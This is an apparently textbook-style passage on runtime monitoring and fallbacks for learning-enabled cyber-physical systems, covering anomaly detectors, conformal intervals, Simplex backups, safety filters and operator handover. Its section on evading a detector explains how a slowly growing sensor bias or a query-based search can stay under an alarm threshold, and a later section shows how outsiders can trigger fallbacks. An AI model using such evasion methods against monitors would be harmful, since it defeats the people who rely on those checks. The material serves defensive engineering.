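Testing cannot cover every input that a controller will receive, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends checks that run while the system operates. Such a check usually consists of a detector and a fallback. The detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour, then takes over from the main controller.

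### How detectors work

A density model estimates how common each observation was in ordinary operation. The anomaly score of an observation $x$ is $-\log \hat p(x)$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated density, so rare observations get high scores. Engineers can fit the same kind of model to the activations inside the controller's neural network.

Another method is to train several models to predict the next state, each on a different sample of the same data, and use the spread of their predictions as the score. The predictions tend to be close together where the models had plenty of data and further apart elsewhere. This score is available before the controller acts. But if a familiar road turns icy, the models may all make the same wrong prediction, which gives a low score.

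A detector can also wait for the next state and compare it with the prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$. The score is then $\|s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}\|^2$.

In the lane-keeping example, suppose the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the car is 0.2 to the right of the centre. The standard rule steers by $-0.124$, so the predicted next position is 0.076 to the right. If the car instead ends up 0.2 to the left, both positions are within two standard deviations of the centre, and a density model would flag neither. But the new position is 2.8 standard deviations of the gusts away from the prediction.

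### Detection rates and delays

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. It tested nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, each starting a third of the way through a flight. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a moment in a faulty flight than to the same moment in a matching clean flight, so random scoring would get 0.5.

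Testing a detector reliably requires comparing faulty and clean flights at the same moments. One detector appeared to reach 0.90 in a comparison of scores before and after the fault, but reached only 0.54 against clean flights, because its scores rose late in every flight, whether or not anything was wrong.

The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.87, measured next-state errors with an ensemble of models. It would have been nearly useless as an alarm because it took an average of 272 steps to react, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began (flights without an alarm count as 334). Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score from a separate set of clean data, and most scores during the fault were below that.

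*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a larger study by the same researchers, compares 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. The table shows averages over four kinds of fault. At the threshold used for the delays, about 5% of clean steps triggered an alarm.

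| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when 95% of faulty steps are detected | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of observations | 0.72 | 61% | 47 |
| Disagreement among models | 0.86 | 35% | 27 |
| Next-state error, one model | 0.91 | 24% | 12 |
| Next-state error, ensemble | 0.92 | 22% | 13 |
| Forward and reverse prediction | 0.96 | 13% | 11 |

The detector in the last row predicts the next state from the current one and the current state from the next. It compares the result with what is normal at that point in a run, then averages over the last 20 steps. A version without the reverse prediction did about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner. Most of the gains came from the averaging, which raised the AUROC for medium-strength faults from 0.93 to 0.97 but lengthened the delay from 2 steps to 6.

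At ten decisions a second, a delay of 11 steps lasts 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres. The results are also somewhat favourable to the detectors. No adversary was involved, and for three of the four kinds of fault, the researchers altered the recordings after the run, so the policy never acted on the false readings.

### The cost of false alarms

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour, and the 5% rate used for the delays in the table means 1,800. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate below 0.003%.

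Most alarms are also false when real faults are rare. Suppose something is wrong on one step in 10,000 and the detector catches 95% of those steps. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one alarm in 106 is real. At the 13% rate of the best detector in the table, about one in 1,350 is. False alarms often come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate interruptions than alarms, but still far too many for a car that stops at every alarm. A person who received this many warnings would probably start to ignore them.

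Requiring several alarms in a row, or averaging the score over time, reduces the number of false alarms. Either remedy delays the true ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous inputs

A detector of unusual inputs measures how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is. In the robot games, harmless random opponents caused almost as much unusual activity in the victim's network as adversarial ones did, so a threshold low enough to flag the adversarial opponents would also have flagged most of the harmless ones.

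Dangerous inputs can also look familiar. One fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* replaced each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier, so the readings were ordinary but out of date. The best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.70 on this fault and took 323 of the 334 steps to raise an alarm.

A monitor can also track the controller's behaviour instead of its inputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks for two kinds of failure in robots. It measures how much the policy's choice of actions changes over time, since erratic changes often accompany failure. It also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, because a robot can fail by consistently doing the wrong thing. Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, which is adequate for a robot folding a towel but less so for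 a car.

### Evading a detector

Suppose an attacker adds a bias $\delta_t$ to the car's position reading, so that the controller receives $y_t = x_t + \delta_t$. A detector that compares each reading with its prediction finds an error of

$$y_{t+1} - y_t - u_t = w_t + (\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t).$$

A constant bias cancels out. A bias that grows by 0.01 per step shifts each error by a tenth of the gusts' standard deviation. After 300 steps, or half a minute, the car is about 3 units from the centre, although its readings still average 0.016. A density model doesn't flag anything unusual either. The 300 errors would add up to about 3 instead of 0, but the wind alone typically moves that total by 1.7 in either direction.

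An attacker who can query the detector does not need to work any of this out. They can try many inputs, discard those that raise an alarm and use the most harmful of the rest. For them, the detector is one more condition in the search:

$$\max_{\text{input}} \; \text{harm} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{score} \le \text{threshold}.$$

The detector still helps if few harmful inputs score below the threshold. Testing this requires attackers who try to get past the detector, and such tests are rare for controllers. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) reports one in which the attackers had access to both a detector and a network that cleaned up suspicious readings. The worst attack lowered the reward of a simulated four-legged robot by 28%.

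In some of the tests the reward went up under attack, which casts doubt on this seemingly good result for the defence. The paper attributes the increase to the difficulty of fooling the policy and a partly random detector at the same time. The search for attacks may also have been too weak, as it was in many tests of language-model defences.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A controller can track how wrong its forecasts have been and leave more room when they get worse, without deciding whether an input is unusual. Conformal prediction does this by putting an interval around each forecast. If a robot has 99 past errors in forecasting where pedestrians will be, it can use the 90th smallest as the radius. The next pedestrian will then be within that radius of the forecast position with at least 90% probability, provided the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones.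 This condition fails if pedestrians change how they walk.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the condition by adjusting the interval after every forecast. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the level that the method uses at step $t$. The interval covers a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. If the outcome falls outside it, $\text{err}_t = 1$, and otherwise $\text{err}_t = 0$. The update is

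$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and widens the interval, while each hit raises the level by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss. If the level falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and the next forecast cannot miss.

For this reason, $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates gives

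$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

and since the left side is limited, the average miss rate cannot be far from the target:

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If the starting level is also 0.1, the right side after 10,000 steps is $0.91/100 = 0.0091$. The robot will have missed between 909 and 1,091 times. The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds for any sequence, even one an adversary chooses after observing the intervals. After only 100 steps, however, the bound is 0.91, which is too loose to be useful.

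Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share price volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals with a fixed level fell well short of the 90% coverage target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals stayed close to it.

### When the misses fall

The bound covers only the long-run average, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one. Starting from a level of 0.1, the robot can miss 12 times in a row before its interval becomes infinite. It then needs 108 hits to return to 0.1.

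Suppose the robot sets its intervals from its last 100 errors, and someone comes close to it for 12 steps out of every 120. If the forecast error keeps growing during those 12 steps, the robot can miss on every one of them. If it is right on the other 108, when nobody is near, its miss rate is exactly 10%, as promised, even though its forecasts fail in every close encounter. An adversary could cause this deliberately, but ordinary pedestrians could also cause it, because they may well be hardest to predict when they are dodging a robot.

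### Planning with adaptive intervals

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) combines these intervals with model predictive control. The planner must keep a safe distance from the whole interval around each forecast position. The paper proves that the average probability of keeping a safe distance approaches the target, as long as the planner can always find a plan that satisfies this rule.

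Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone that had to avoid a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. Their adaptive planner often failed to find a plan. It found one in 84% of runs with a target miss rate of 2.5%, and in 81% with a target of 5%, while two less adaptive methods found one in 87% to 98% of runs. When the adaptive planner had a plan, it avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time and stayed closer to it than the other methods did, so it wasted less effort on detours. Dixit and colleagues suggest adding a backup controller for the cases without a plan.

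The same difficulty appears in crowds. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptive planner of this kind on a simulated robot among eight pedestrians. When the pedestrians' behaviour changed, the intervals repeatedly became infinite, and the robot reached its goal in time in only 20% of runs. The robot never reached its goal in time in another test, where a crowd walked towards it.

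Their own method lets the planner break the rule at first, then checks the resulting plan against the intervals. If the plan fails, the robot checks a list of simpler moves, such as holding its course, slowing down or braking while turning. If none of them passes either, it brakes and records that it had no certified action. Their bound on the share of steps with too little clearance is

$$\delta + r_T + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(B_t + N_t),$$

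where $\delta$ is the target miss rate and $r_T$ shrinks to zero over time. $B_t$ is 1 if the robot has lost track of a pedestrian, and $N_t$ is 1 if it has no certified action. With a target of 10%, a robot that lacks a certified action on 15% of its steps can guarantee no better than 25%. Nothing in the theorem limits how often this happens, and a hostile crowd could make it happen often.

In the main comparison, which had only ten runs per setting, Guo and colleagues' robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs in every setting and came too close to someone in at most 10%. In a separate test with eight pedestrians, it always reached its goal but came too close to someone in 20% of runs, compared with 10% for the planner that kept stalling.

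A learned policy can also receive the intervals as an extra observation. Yao, Zhang and colleagues trained a robot this way in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025). The robot succeeded in 96.9% of runs under its training conditions and coped better than earlier methods when the pedestrians' speed or behaviour changed.

### A verified backup controller

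The best-known fallback design is the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple, verifiable backup. A decision module chooses between them at each step.

The switching rule depends on the set of recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as the safe states from which the backup can keep the system safe forever. The module has to switch to the backup before the system leaves this set. A common method is to shrink the set by the furthest the system could move in one step, and switch as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

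A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with backup brakes that slow it at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop. It travels 1 metre between decisions, so the module switches to the backup brakes when an obstacle is 11 metres away. If the road is wet and braking is half as strong, the car needs 20 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 6.7 metres per second, even though every part of the system worked as designed. The guarantee covers only the disturbances that the engineers allowed for when they computed the recoverable set.

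*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the backup and the decision module must both work correctly. Running two learned controllers side by side is a poor substitute because learned components often share the same faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

Engineers disagree about how much they need to verify. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some put most of the effort into verifying the backup, the monitor and the switch. Others don't require a verified backup. Their system computes safe trajectories during operation and always keeps the latest one to fall back on. Safety then depends on the model that predicts those trajectories, which must still represent the disturbances accurately.

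### Safety filters

A safety filter changes only the actions it classifies as unsafe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a filter as a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. Most filters either replace an unsafe action with the fallback policy's action or change it to the nearest safe one.

Suppose the edge of the lane is 1 unit from the centre and gusts are assumed to be at most 0.1. The car must then be within 0.9 of the centre before the wind acts. If the car is at 0.8 and the policy proposes steering by $+0.3$, a filter that picks the nearest safe action steers by $+0.1$ instead, while a filter that switches to the standard rule steers by $-0.494$. The nearest safe action changes the policy's choice less, but it leaves no margin for gusts larger than assumed, so a gust of 0.15 pushes the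 car over the edge. With the standard rule, the same gust leaves the car at 0.456.

A filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state, as *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) stresses, and enough power to act on it. *Not an Accident* (2026) points out that a humanoid robot's filter can engage correctly and still be unable to prevent a collision.

### Handing over to a person

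A person can recognise situations that no engineer listed in advance, but needs time to do so. If a remote operator takes ten seconds to understand what is happening, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time. Handing control to the operator therefore assumes that disturbances develop slowly, or that the car can first reach a state in which waiting is safe. This usually means stopping, so the car needs an automatic fallback even with an operator available.

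The operator's attention is limited too. If one person supervises 20 cars, someone who sets off alarms in several of them at once can leave the rest without help.

### Fallbacks as targets

Any fallback that outsiders can trigger gives them some control over the system. For example, people stopped robotaxis by exploiting a cautious response that worked as intended.

A threshold that is right for accidents can make this kind of interference easy. Suppose stopping delays the car by 30 seconds and a collision is treated as being as bad as a million seconds of delay. The car should then stop whenever the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 33,000, so someone who wants to stop it only has to create a slight appearance of danger. Similarly, a person who moves erratically in front of a robot with adaptive intervals can widen the intervals until the robot has no acceptable plan.

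The damage from a false trigger depends on what happens after the switch to the backup controller. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), so one false trigger ends normal operation. Phan and colleagues let the main controller return and retrain it on the situations that caused the switch. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. With either design, an attacker has to keep triggering the fallback to keep the system out of action, but a traffic cone left on a car's bonnet can do this with little effort.

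Designers can also make the fallback less disruptive. A delivery robot that slows to walking pace near an erratic pedestrian gives that person less power over it than one that stops until an operator responds. But slowing down is safe only if the robot can still stop in time, so the designer again has to assume a limit on what the pedestrian will do.
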